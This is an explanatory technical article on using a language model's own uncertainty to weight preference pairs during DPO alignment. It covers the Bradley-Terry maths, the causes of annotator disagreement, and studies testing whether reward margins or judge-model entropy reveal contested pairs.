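# Using a model's own uncertainty to weight training examples during preference alignment

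## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and the meanings of uncertainty

Preference alignment is a stage of language model training. Developers show a judge, either a person or another model, two answers to the same prompt and record which one the judge prefers. They then train the language model to produce answers more like the preferred ones. Comparisons are useful because many qualities of a good answer, such as tact, are easier to recognise than to specify.

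Standard preference alignment gives every comparison equal weight in the objective. But some comparisons record a matter of taste on which other people would have chosen differently, some record a mistake made through inattention, and some are correct but hard for the model to learn. Several methods therefore multiply each comparison's loss by a weight computed from the model's own uncertainty, which costs far less than collecting new human votes. Some of these methods give uncertain examples more weight and others give them less, partly because "uncertainty" covers several quantities with different causes.

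### From several votes to one label

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label that names the better answer. The label may be based on one vote or many. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, write α for the share of raters who prefer one answer to the other. The usual training record drops α and keeps only the majority's choice, so a 5–0 vote and a 3–2 vote produce identical entries. α can rarely be recovered, because the vast majority of datasets when Chen and colleagues wrote either relied on a single rater or published only the aggregate. A few datasets do keep the spread of votes. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, name MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, in which votes were split on a substantial fraction of comparisons.

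Some preference labels come from a language model instead of people. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) notes that UltraFeedback, a dataset used throughout this literature, contains answers from several language models, with judgments by GPT-4. Such labels reflect the judge model's habits. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) mentions length and confident wording among the superficial cues that distort preference labels.

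A forced choice also prevents annotators from expressing indifference. In data where people could declare a tie, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of competing models, and 21.1% where the two models were closely matched. Without a tie option, such judgments become arbitrary labels, a source of noise that Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) single out in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*.

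### The Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss

To learn from pairs, a model needs some rule that connects the quality of two answers to the chance that a rater picks one of them. Nearly all the work here uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer y to a prompt x a numerical score, or reward, r(x, y), and assumes

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

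The difference between the two scores is the margin. The logistic function σ turns it into a probability, so a margin of 0 gives 0.5, a margin of 1 gives 0.73, and a margin of 3 gives 0.95. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. One can derive the formula by assuming that each answer's perceived quality is its score plus random noise, with the same noise distribution for every answer. This last assumption is a limitation, as Fang and colleagues explain, because the model can then represent disagreement among raters only by shrinking the margin, which is also how it represents two answers of similar quality.

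Developers train a reward model to give each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one. This loss is small when the preferred answer scores much higher. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

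*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method of that name, DPO, which trains the language model on the pairs directly. DPO reads a reward off the language model itself:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the whole answer y after the prompt x. The reference model π_ref is normally a frozen copy of the same model from before this stage. The positive constant β, which the developer chooses, sets how strongly training holds the model to its reference. Z(x) is a normalising term that depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of the other. What remains is the DPO margin:

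M = β { log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] }.

M measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. The label probability, p = σ(M), is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded preference when treated as a Bradley-Terry preference model. The DPO loss for one pair is −log p.

The gradient of this loss shows how strongly each pair acts on the model. The derivative of σ(M) is σ(M)(1 − σ(M)), so the derivative of −log σ(M) with respect to M is −(1 − σ(M)), or −(1 − p). The reference model is frozen and contributes nothing to the gradient of M. By the chain rule,

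∇loss = −β (1 − p) [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)].

The bracket fixes the direction of the update, towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, and the factor 1 − p scales it. A pair with p = 0.95, which the model already ranks as labelled, gets a factor of 0.05, while a pair with p = 0.10 gets 0.90, eighteen times as much. Plain DPO therefore already weights each pair by the model's own error on it. Adding a weight w makes the total weight w(1 − p), provided the training code treats w as a constant. If the gradient also passes through w, a further term appears, as it does with the focal loss. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss, used to train reward models, also contains the factor 1 − p.

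Because 1 − p stays above zero at every finite margin, each label keeps pushing p towards 1, even a label that won by three votes to two. Chen and colleagues derive the ratio π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x) that perfect optimisation would reach if it had the true vote shares. It would equal the reference model's ratio times (α / (1 − α))^(1/β), where α is the share of votes for y_w. With β = 0.1, a 60–40 split multiplies the ratio by about 58, and a unanimous vote makes it infinite. They warn against mistaking one rater's vote for unanimity, but with a single vote the DPO loss has no minimum at any finite margin.

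Before the first update, π equals π_ref, so M = 0 and p = 0.5 for every pair in the dataset. This matters for every method that takes its weights from p. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out that the gradient initially has the same factor of 1/2 for every pair. DPO's implicit confidence therefore contains no information about individual pairs until training moves π away from π_ref. For this reason, Cho and colleagues, whose method corrects labels according to the margin, start with a period of ordinary DPO. They then measure each margin against a running mean and standard deviation. The alternative is to take p from a separate reward model that is already trained.

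The value of p also depends on β. *LSC-DPO* (2026) stresses that β and the difference in log-ratios affect the loss only through their product. If the difference is 10, p is 0.52 with β = 0.01, the value Liu and colleagues used for one of their models; 0.73 with β = 0.1; and 0.99 with β = 0.5. The same log-probabilities can therefore give a p near 0.5 or near 1, depending on a setting the developer chose for other reasons, so a rule such as "trust pairs above 0.9" does not carry over to a training run with a different β.

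### Four situations behind an uncertain pair

A model could have a p near 0.5 on a pair, or contradict the label, for at least four reasons.

The pair may be contested, with people disagreeing over taste, values or interpretation. *Improving Instruction Following in Language Models through Proxy-Based Uncertainty Estimation* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of annotators who like direct answers and annotators who like diplomatic ones. More votes would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't remove it. The pair may instead be mislabelled because the rater misread an answer or pressed the wrong button, in which case a second look would reverse the label.

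A pair can also be hard for a particular model, which fails to rank the answers correctly even though people agree on them and the label is right. Another model may rank the same pair correctly with ease. DPO often fails to correct these rankings. When Chen and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia, fewer than 10% of the pairs it had initially ranked wrongly were ranked correctly at the point of lowest validation loss. (They rank answers by π itself. Since p measures movement away from the reference, a pair can have p above 0.5 while the model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability.) In their examples, the pairs that were hard to learn had much longer answers than the easy ones.

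Finally, the two answers may be nearly tied in quality. The label is then close to a coin toss, and little depends on it.

A developer would want to handle these cases differently. A mislabelled pair should be removed or have its label reversed, whereas a hard pair may deserve extra attention. The right response to a contested pair depends partly on whose preferences the model ought to follow. Published definitions often combine these cases. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) sorts UltraFeedback by the gap between the two answers' judge scores and calls the pairs with the smallest gaps "difficult", although many may be near ties that no model could usefully learn to rank. The "tie" category of Cho and colleagues includes pairs of equally good answers, pairs of equally bad answers, and pairs for which the model's current margin gives too little evidence. Pairs of this last kind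 can leave the category as the model trains, even though their text stays the same.

Contested and nearly tied pairs are especially hard to tell apart using comparisons alone. Suppose that people's valuations of each answer follow a bell curve with its own mean and spread. The chance that a rater prefers the first answer then depends on the gap between the means divided by the combined spread. For example, answers that divide people sharply might have a gap of 0.5 and a spread of 2, while answers that everybody finds much the same might have a gap of 0.1 and a spread of 0.4. Both ratios are 0.25, so both predict a vote of about 60 to 40. Fang and colleagues prove more generally that multiplying all means and spreads by the same constant leaves every preference probability unchanged. To resolve this, they propose collecting judgments of single answers against two fixed quality thresholds,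 which they show are enough to determine both the mean and the spread.

### Lack of knowledge and irreducible variation

Statisticians divide uncertainty by whether more information would reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model can shrink it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the thing itself, as with the next throw of a fair die. For preference pairs the division has a standard formula. It uses entropy, which for two options with probabilities p and 1 − p is

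H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

and which runs from 0 bits, when one option is certain, to 1 bit at an even split. Given several plausible models, each with its own p for the pair, Lee and colleagues take the average of the individual entropies as the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is the entropy of the average p minus that first quantity.

If four models all give p = 0.5, the entropy of their average prediction and the average of their entropies are both 1 bit, so the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. If two models instead give p = 0.95 and two give p = 0.05, the average prediction is still 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each model's own entropy is only 0.29 bits, and the remaining 0.71 bits are epistemic. A single p of 0.5 is consistent with both cases.

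The four situations fit this scheme only in part. Contested and nearly tied pairs involve aleatoric uncertainty, while pairs that are hard because the model has seen too few similar ones involve epistemic uncertainty. A labelling mistake fits neither category, because the recorded label can be wrong even when every model is certain about the pair. The boundary between the categories can also shift if the developer knows who is voting, since part of the variation between voters then becomes predictable. Methods that learn separate reward functions for groups or individuals exploit this.

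Researchers also differ on how to measure aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses the spread of several annotators' ratings. Lee and colleagues compute it from the model's outputs, and in their data it closely follows the reward gap. In practice, an "aleatoric" score of this kind largely repeats the information in that gap, and whether it also reflects human disagreement has to be tested. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a study of content moderation, compared a model's stated probabilities with the split among human raters and found a poor match that recalibration only partly corrected.

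### What the methods measure

Four quantities do most of the work in practice.

*Token entropy* measures how spread out the model's probabilities are for the next token (a word or word fragment), and is usually averaged over an answer. It is high wherever many continuations are plausible, such as at the start of a sentence that could begin in a dozen equally good ways. Lee and colleagues consider adding up the uncertainty of individual tokens an often impractical way to judge the uncertainty of a whole response.

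*Entropy over sampled answers* requires asking the model the same question several times. If a model acting as a judge picks answer A in seven of ten runs and B in the other three, the entropy is 0.88 bits. For free-form text, someone must first decide which samples count as the same answer.

The *reward margin* is the difference between the two scores and converts directly into p. It reflects uncertainty about which answer is better but does not measure how reliable the scores are.

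*Spread across an ensemble* addresses that gap by comparing the scores of several models, or of one model with different internal units randomly deleted (dropout). *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and found that they disagreed about identical prompts and answers. The ten models shared a foundation, as ensembles of this size usually do to save computation. If the foundation has a fault, all the members can have it, and their spread will be small on the pairs they all get wrong.

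*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four such estimators, three based on ensembles or dropout and one Bayesian, across datasets and model sizes. None was consistently best, and the size of the underlying model and whether it had already been trained as a reward model mattered more. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, was fairly good, with an average error below 0.1. But calibration describes groups of labels, not individual ones. If 95% of the labels in the group with p = 0.95 agree with the model, the group is calibrated, regardless of how many of those labels rest on split votes.

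The label probability p also differs from entropy in that it depends on which answer the record names as preferred. This difference determines the behavior of many of the weighting rules. Entropy measures only how unevenly the model divides its probability between the two answers, so H(0.95) and H(0.05) are both 0.29 bits. But at p = 0.95 the model agrees with the label and DPO's factor is 0.05, while at p = 0.05 the model contradicts the label and the factor is 0.95. A rule based on entropy must treat these two pairs alike, while one based on p can treat them as opposites, though it has to assume something about whether the model or the label is at fault.

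### Five example pairs

Five invented pairs let us compare weighting rules on the same numbers. Each pair has votes from five annotators, and the majority's choice is its label. Each also has a p from a trained scorer, which can be a reward model or a language model partway through DPO. The factor 1 − p is the same for both.

| Pair | Votes | Label probability p | Model entropy (bits) | Vote entropy (bits) | DPO factor 1 − p |
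|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5–0 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 5–0 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 5–0 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3–2 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 3–2 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.45 |

Pair 1 is clear to both people and the model. Pairs 2 and 3 are clear to people but hard for the model, which is undecided on pair 2 and confidently wrong on pair 3. Pairs 4 and 5 are contested by assumption, since a 3–2 vote could equally come from a near tie. The model's doubt on pair 5 happens to coincide with the annotators' division. On pair 4, the model is as sure as it is on pair 1, although a p matching the vote would be 0.6.

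Pairs 1 and 4 match in every column that comes from the model, and pairs 2 and 5 also match each other. No function of p can therefore weight pair 1 differently from pair 4, or pair 2 differently from pair 5. The votes do distinguish them, although five votes are a small sample. If a population is divided 60 to 40, all five votes will go to the majority's answer about 8% of the time.

Pair 3's label is unlikely to be wrong, because five annotators who each err independently one time in ten would all err together on only one pair in 100,000. Without the votes, though, pair 3 looks like a mislabelled pair, because the model contradicts its label with 90% confidence. Luo and colleagues calculate how well anyone could tell reversed labels from correct ones using a single annotation. If the two were equally common and the true margin were known exactly, the best possible test would still err with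 probability 1 / (1 + e^|M|), where |M| is the size of the margin. That probability is 10% for a margin as large as pair 3's and 45% for one as small as pair 2's. Real scorers have only an estimated margin, and on pair 3 the estimate has the wrong sign, so a procedure that relied on it would reverse a label on which all five annotators agreed.

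## Whether reward margins reveal contested pairs

Among the five example pairs, pairs 2 and 5 both have small margins, but the vote was unanimous on pair 2 and split on pair 5. If small margins went with split votes much more often than with unanimous ones in real data, developers could use the margin in place of the individual votes that most datasets lack. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct test in *Diverging Preferences*. They released the individual votes behind two datasets that had previously been public only in aggregated form.

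### Two datasets with the votes kept

MultiPref contains about 10,000 preference pairs. Four annotators judged each pair, either calling a tie or saying which answer was better and whether it was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, who rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues took the difference between an annotator's two ratings as that person's preference, counting a difference of 1 as slight and 2 or more as significant.

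A pair counts as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. This exception excludes many near ties, where a split vote means little. About 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 are diverging. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other.

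The standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out much of the disagreement between annotators. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) recruited two extra annotators whenever the first three ratings were more than two points apart, then kept only the three ratings closest to one another. They also dropped about 10% of the samples because the ratings were still too far apart. They recognised that such gaps can come from subjectivity as well as misunderstanding, but filtering on agreement removes both. Zhang and colleagues put the excluded ratings back.

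The share of diverging pairs also depends on who votes. Two of MultiPref's four votes come from crowdworkers and two from screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of the pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the members of each group agreed with each other, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Four experts, or four crowdworkers, would have agreed on some pairs that count as diverging here.

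### Why the annotators disagreed

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of divergence. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
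| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |

In one underspecified prompt, a user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program. In one answer the model introduced itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request. In a disagreement over length, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the answers were 356 and 53 words long.

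Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotator error, since more than 75% of the cases involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear task. But they inferred these causes by reading the answers, without asking the annotators. If an annotator misreads one of two answers that also differ in length, the result looks like a disagreement about length. Their list of causes has no category for carelessness, and its "errors" are mistakes in the answers, such as invented facts, which some annotators missed or thought minor. Annotator error could therefore be more common than their table suggests.

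Even so, the table is hard to reconcile with the usual view that a dissenting vote is noise around a correct label. When people split over length, the majority label records which length most of the three to five people asked preferred, and the dissenters have not made a mistake.

### The margin as a detector

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and evaluated them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. Some used the Bradley-Terry loss, and others, on HelpSteer2 only, learned to predict each answer's rating. They trained each kind once on aggregated labels and once with every vote as a separate example. On MultiPref they also tested two large public reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 (27 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Reward (70 billion).

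They then used the size of the reward gap between the two answers to detect diverging pairs, treating a smaller gap as stronger evidence of divergence. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair above a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

In the five-pair example, there are six ways to match a contested pair (4 or 5) with an agreed pair (1, 2 or 3). Each match scores 1 if the contested pair's gap is smaller, 0.5 if the gaps are equal, and 0 if it is larger. Pair 5 has a smaller gap than pairs 1 and 3 and the same gap as pair 2, so it scores 2.5. Pair 4 has the same gap as pair 1 and a larger gap than pairs 2 and 3, so it scores 0.5. The total is 3 out of 6, an AUROC of 0.5.

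The real reward models did no better. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.400 for Nemotron to 0.494 for Skywork, and the models that Zhang and colleagues trained scored between 0.438 and 0.489. Training on every vote instead of the majority label made almost no difference.

An AUROC below 0.5 matters if a developer gives less weight to pairs with small gaps to try to reduce the influence of contested labels. At 0.5, this would reduce the weight of contested and agreed pairs about equally. At 0.400, the contested pair has the larger gap in 60% of comparisons with an agreed pair, so agreed pairs would tend to lose more weight. The values slightly above 0.400 are weaker evidence of such a reversal. If 11% of the 500 MultiPref test pairs were positive cases, the standard error would be about 0.04, and only Nemotron's result would be clearly below chance. Any agreed ties among the negative cases would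 also lower the AUROC, since their gaps should be small.

Reward models give smaller margins to pairs that most annotators call a tie. The Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave its favoured answer an average probability of 0.79 when people agreed on a winner and 0.66 when most of them called a tie. *CAMEL* (2026) measured a judge model's confidence as the gap between the log-probabilities of its two possible verdicts, and found that accuracy against the recorded labels rose sharply with that gap.

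These results are compatible with the failure to detect contested pairs. A model that has learned the majority's preference for longer answers can be confident on a pair where people disagree about length, as in pair 4, and its prediction will usually match the majority label. Confidence can also be low on a pair that is easy for people but hard for the model, like pair 2.

Contested pairs are also common when one answer comes from a much better model. Jha sorted MultiPref's pairs by the difference in overall quality between the two models that wrote the answers. The expert and crowd majorities differed on 48.1% of pairs from closely matched models and on 51.4% of pairs from models far apart. A single model's uncertainty tracks human disagreement somewhat better in image classification, where *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.24 to 0.55.

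Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check on a language model acting as a judge, using the prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark. On MultiPref the judge named a winner on 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of pairs where people agreed on a winner. It did so on only 42.6% of agreed ties, so it was able to declare a tie but seldom did when people were divided. On HelpSteer2 it named a winner somewhat less often on diverging pairs, 57.3% against 64.6%. The difference vanished on the pairs with significant preferences in both directions, where the figure was 65.0%. (Whether the entropy of a prompted model's verdicts does better is a separate question, taken up in the next section.)

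### Why a single score can hide a split vote

Training on all the votes did not help, even though a 3–2 vote then contributes three examples in one direction and two in the other. An example in *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows how this can happen even with unlimited data. The paper studies "hidden context", meaning anything that influences a vote but is missing from the model's input, such as the voter's identity.

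In their example, the alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1, and there are two equally common kinds of voter. Both kinds value any alternative below 0.8 at its own number. One kind values any alternative from 0.8 upwards at twice its number, and the other values it at zero.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on comparisons between random alternatives ranks each one by its average share of the vote against all the others, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. Here, alternative 0.9 gets 50% of the vote on average and alternative 0.1 gets 20%, so the model gives 0.9 a clearly higher score. But voters split evenly in a direct contest between the two, because half of them value 0.9 at 1.8 and the other half value it at zero. The model's margin therefore doesn't reveal that the pair is as contested as possible.

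Each alternative has only one score, which is used in all of its comparisons. The alternative 0.9 gets half the vote against both 0.1 and 0.7, but a score low enough to bring it level with 0.1 would wrongly predict that it loses to 0.7. Adding a second number for the spread of people's valuations helps, because if 0.9 has a large spread, its predicted chance of winning can be close to a half against both. When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models with this second output on the example, the models correctly predicted a large spread from 0.8 upwards.

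They also tested the idea on a real dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They computed the share of the total variation in scores that the answers explain, attributing the rest to hidden context. This share was 0.89 for a model trained on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for one trained on the harmlessness labels, and 0.53 for one trained on both without information about which was which. The dataset has one label per pair, so this method can detect that a dataset mixes different standards without repeated votes, but identifying the individual pairs on which people would disagree is harder.

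### Predicting the spread of votes

Zhang and colleagues built on this approach. Their mean-and-variance model predicts, for each answer, the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the bell curve of people's valuations. An annotator's preference between answers A and B is then the difference between two draws, one from each curve. That difference has mean μ_A − μ_B and variance

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

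Someone who likes one of two similar answers will probably like the other, and the correlation ρ accounts for this. During training, ρ equals the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant.

Fixed cut points divide the difference into preference categories. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and one above 1.5 is a significant preference for A. Differences below −0.5 favour B in the same steps. The area under the curve between two cut points is the predicted share of annotators who choose that category. Training minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the predicted and actual shares.

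Suppose the reward difference between A and B has a mean of 1. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of annotators slightly prefer A, 16% significantly prefer A, 16% call a tie, and almost nobody prefers B. With a standard deviation of 2, it predicts that 40% significantly prefer A while 23% prefer B, about half of them significantly. Because the reward gap is the same in both cases, Zhang and colleagues flag diverging pairs by computing |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), tuning λ on separate data. A low value suggests divergence.

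Another model, trained on HelpSteer2, predicts the whole distribution of ratings from 1 to 5. Its measure of divisiveness is the predicted probability of a 1 multiplied by that of a 5. The product is 0.09 if both probabilities are 30%, but close to zero if nearly all the probability is on 3. The measure therefore separates answers that divide people from answers they all find mediocre.

| Reward model | Training labels | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
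|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Majority | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry | All votes | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | All votes, winner only | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance | All votes, with ties and strength | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Distribution of ratings | All ratings | – | 0.648 |

The mean-and-variance model that used ties and strength of preference also predicted which answer people preferred as accurately as the Bradley-Terry models did. The version trained only on winners, using the original loss of Siththaranjan and colleagues, was much less accurate (53% on MultiPref, against 66%).

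An AUROC of 0.648 is modest. Suppose 15% of pairs are diverging, and the detector's scores for diverging and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the other pairs would catch only about 23% of the diverging ones, and roughly seven in ten flagged pairs would be false alarms. That may be good enough for choosing which pairs to send to more annotators, but it is a weak basis for discarding data.

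Zhang and colleagues used the rating model for a task of the first kind. They ranked the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by a language model, by how divisive it predicted the answers of five leading models would be, and read the top 50. In 21 cases some models had complied and others had refused, and in 8 the task was underspecified. WildBench's judge preferred the complying answer in all 21. Without a count for randomly chosen prompts, we can't tell how much the ranking helped.

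### What the detector has to learn from

Comparing the rows suggests that individual votes help only if the model can represent a spread. The strength of people's preferences seems to matter too. One reason to expect this is that votes naming only a winner leave the scale of the spread undetermined, as Fang and colleagues proved. Fixed cut points for "slightly" and "significantly" determine the scale, because doubling every mean and spread would turn slight preferences into significant ones. When Fang and colleagues trained a mean-and-variance model on vote shares without such cut points, its spread was strongly correlated with its mean and therefore added little. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also found that strength helps predict other people's votes in HelpSteer3, a related dataset. When the other annotators agreed on a winner, a further annotator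 was more likely to agree with them if their preferences were stronger.

A reward model may be able to detect disagreement without training on individual votes. Zhang and colleagues' experiment does not rule this out, because they did not train a mean-and-variance model on majority labels. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), by Wang, He and colleagues, offers some evidence for it. Their model starts from random noise and refines it into a score, and repeating this many times gives a distribution that can have several peaks. They trained it on ratings of 19 attributes pooled from several public datasets, apparently without repeated votes on the same answer. On HelpSteer2, its helpfulness scores formed separate clusters for 37.6% of answers whose human ratings were within one point of each other, 55.5% of answers whose ratings differed by more, and 63.2% of answers with both low and high ratings.

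These clusters would have an AUROC of about 0.59 for the wider range and 0.63 for the polarised answers if used as a yes-or-no detector. Zhang and colleagues achieved a similar result, but for pairs instead of single answers. Pooled ratings from many sources may already contain enough disagreement for a model to learn from.

A single vote per pair can also be enough in principle, if it is one person's vote rather than a majority's. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer B on many similar pairs. If each pair has one random vote, the labels will favour B 60% of the time, and a model trained to predict them will learn 0.6. If each label is instead the majority of five votes, it will favour B 68% of the time, and with more votes per pair the figure approaches 100%. Majority voting gives cleaner labels but loses information about how divided people are. A later section covers how to turn the votes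 into training weights.

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained judge models to estimate what share of people would prefer an answer. They compared two ways of dividing 50,000 votes, either one on each of 50,000 prompts or ten on each of 5,000. For Gemma-2-9B, one vote per prompt gave the smaller mean squared error (0.076, against 0.097), though the two versions also used different training methods. The votes came from another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, playing randomly chosen personas, so the result may not carry over to human disagreement.

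Their results also show why matching vote shares more closely may not improve the detection of contested pairs. Without training, Gemma's probabilities had an error of 0.116. Rescaling its confidence by a single constant reduced the error to 0.084, which achieved about four-fifths of the improvement from the best training. But this rescaling keeps the pairs in the same order of confidence, so it cannot change the AUROC for finding contested ones.

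No one seems to have published a direct repeat of the AUROC test on newer reward models. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters on roughly ten thousand pairs, in two datasets of English conversations judged mainly for general quality or helpfulness. Larger models trained on individual votes might do better. Size alone is unlikely to be enough, since the largest reward model tested, with 70 billion parameters, had the lowest AUROC.

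## Whether a language model's entropy matches the spread of human votes

A reward model gives each answer a single score, and the gap between two scores did not show which pairs people disagreed on. A language model used as a judge provides more information because it assigns a probability to every possible verdict. If 60% of people prefer answer A, a judge could in principle put 60% of its probability on A. To test this, several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare judges' probabilities with multiple people's votes on the same item.

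Researchers obtain a model's distribution over verdicts by reading the probability of each possible verdict at the point where the model states one, by asking the same question many times and counting the verdicts, or by asking the model what percentage of people would choose each option. These methods can give quite different results for the same model.

### Judges of chat answers

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the spread of human votes with the spread of verdict probabilities from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 961 comparisons, each with at least two votes, from MT-Bench, a set of chat conversations in which people picked the better of two answers or called a tie. For each comparison, they computed the standard deviation of the votes and of the model's distribution. They then used Spearman's rank correlation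 to check whether sorting the comparisons by each standard deviation gave a similar order. The correlation is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

When the models gave a verdict without reasoning first, GPT-4o's correlation was between 0.24 and 0.27. The result for Llama, the smaller model, depended on the format of the question. Its correlation was 0.24 when it scored both answers in one prompt and 0.14 when it scored them separately, but there was almost no correlation (−0.04) when it only named a winner.

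A correlation of 0.25 is weak, but it can still help a developer find the pairs that people disagree on most. Suppose the developer flags the quarter of pairs on which the model is least certain. If model uncertainty and human disagreement both follow bell curves, about 36% of the flagged pairs will be in the quarter that divides people most, compared with 25% of pairs chosen at random.

Wang and colleagues also tested 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, which several people had rated on five attributes. The spread of GPT-4o's scores correlated with the spread of human ratings at 0.36 for correctness, 0.32 for coherence and 0.24 for helpfulness, but at practically zero for complexity and verbosity. Llama showed the same pattern with lower correlations. The model's scores were about equally spread out on all five attributes, which counts against Wang and colleagues' suspicion that the scores it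 had already given made it more certain about later attributes. On HelpSteer2's pairwise preferences, the part of the dataset most like DPO training data, they found no correlation. Both models' choices there depended heavily on which answer came first in the prompt.

Letting the judge reason before its verdict narrows its distribution over verdicts. When GPT-4o picked winners on MT-Bench, reasoning first reduced the average standard deviation from 0.114 to 0.012, with verdicts scored from 0 to 1. Once the model has written an argument for one answer, that argument largely determines the verdict. The correlation with human disagreement fell much less, from 0.27 to 0.19, so the remaining uncertainty still tended to be higher where people disagreed more.

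### Asking a model to predict disagreement

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models directly what share of annotators would say yes to a question. They gave the models the annotators' guidelines and warned them that people might disagree. The questions were whether a post is hate speech, whether a Reddit comment expresses positive, negative or ambiguous emotions, and whether one HelpSteer2 answer is more helpful than another.

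Their main measure is *variance correlation*. If a share p of annotators say yes to an item, the variance of their votes is p(1 − p), which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 0.25 for an even split. If the model predicts a share q, its variance is q(1 − q). Variance correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between these two quantities across all items:

VarCorr = corr(p(1 − p), q(1 − q)).

Like entropy, variance is the same for p and 1 − p. A model's variance can therefore correlate perfectly with the variance of human votes even if the model predicts the wrong majority on every item.

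In 95% of matched comparisons, asking for a percentage gave a higher variance correlation than counting ten sampled answers. Counting predicted the majority's choice better. A developer who samples a judge repeatedly to get more accurate labels may therefore get a poor measure of disagreement from the same samples.

Ni and colleagues also tested whether reasoning helps. They ran ordinary chat models with and without a request to reason, and compared them with DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models distilled from it. R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and programming. On a random sample of HelpSteer2 pairs, the average variance correlation was 0.14 for ordinary models that answered at once, 0.18 for those that reasoned, and 0.14 for the R1 family. On hate speech, all three averages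 were between 0.36 and 0.37.

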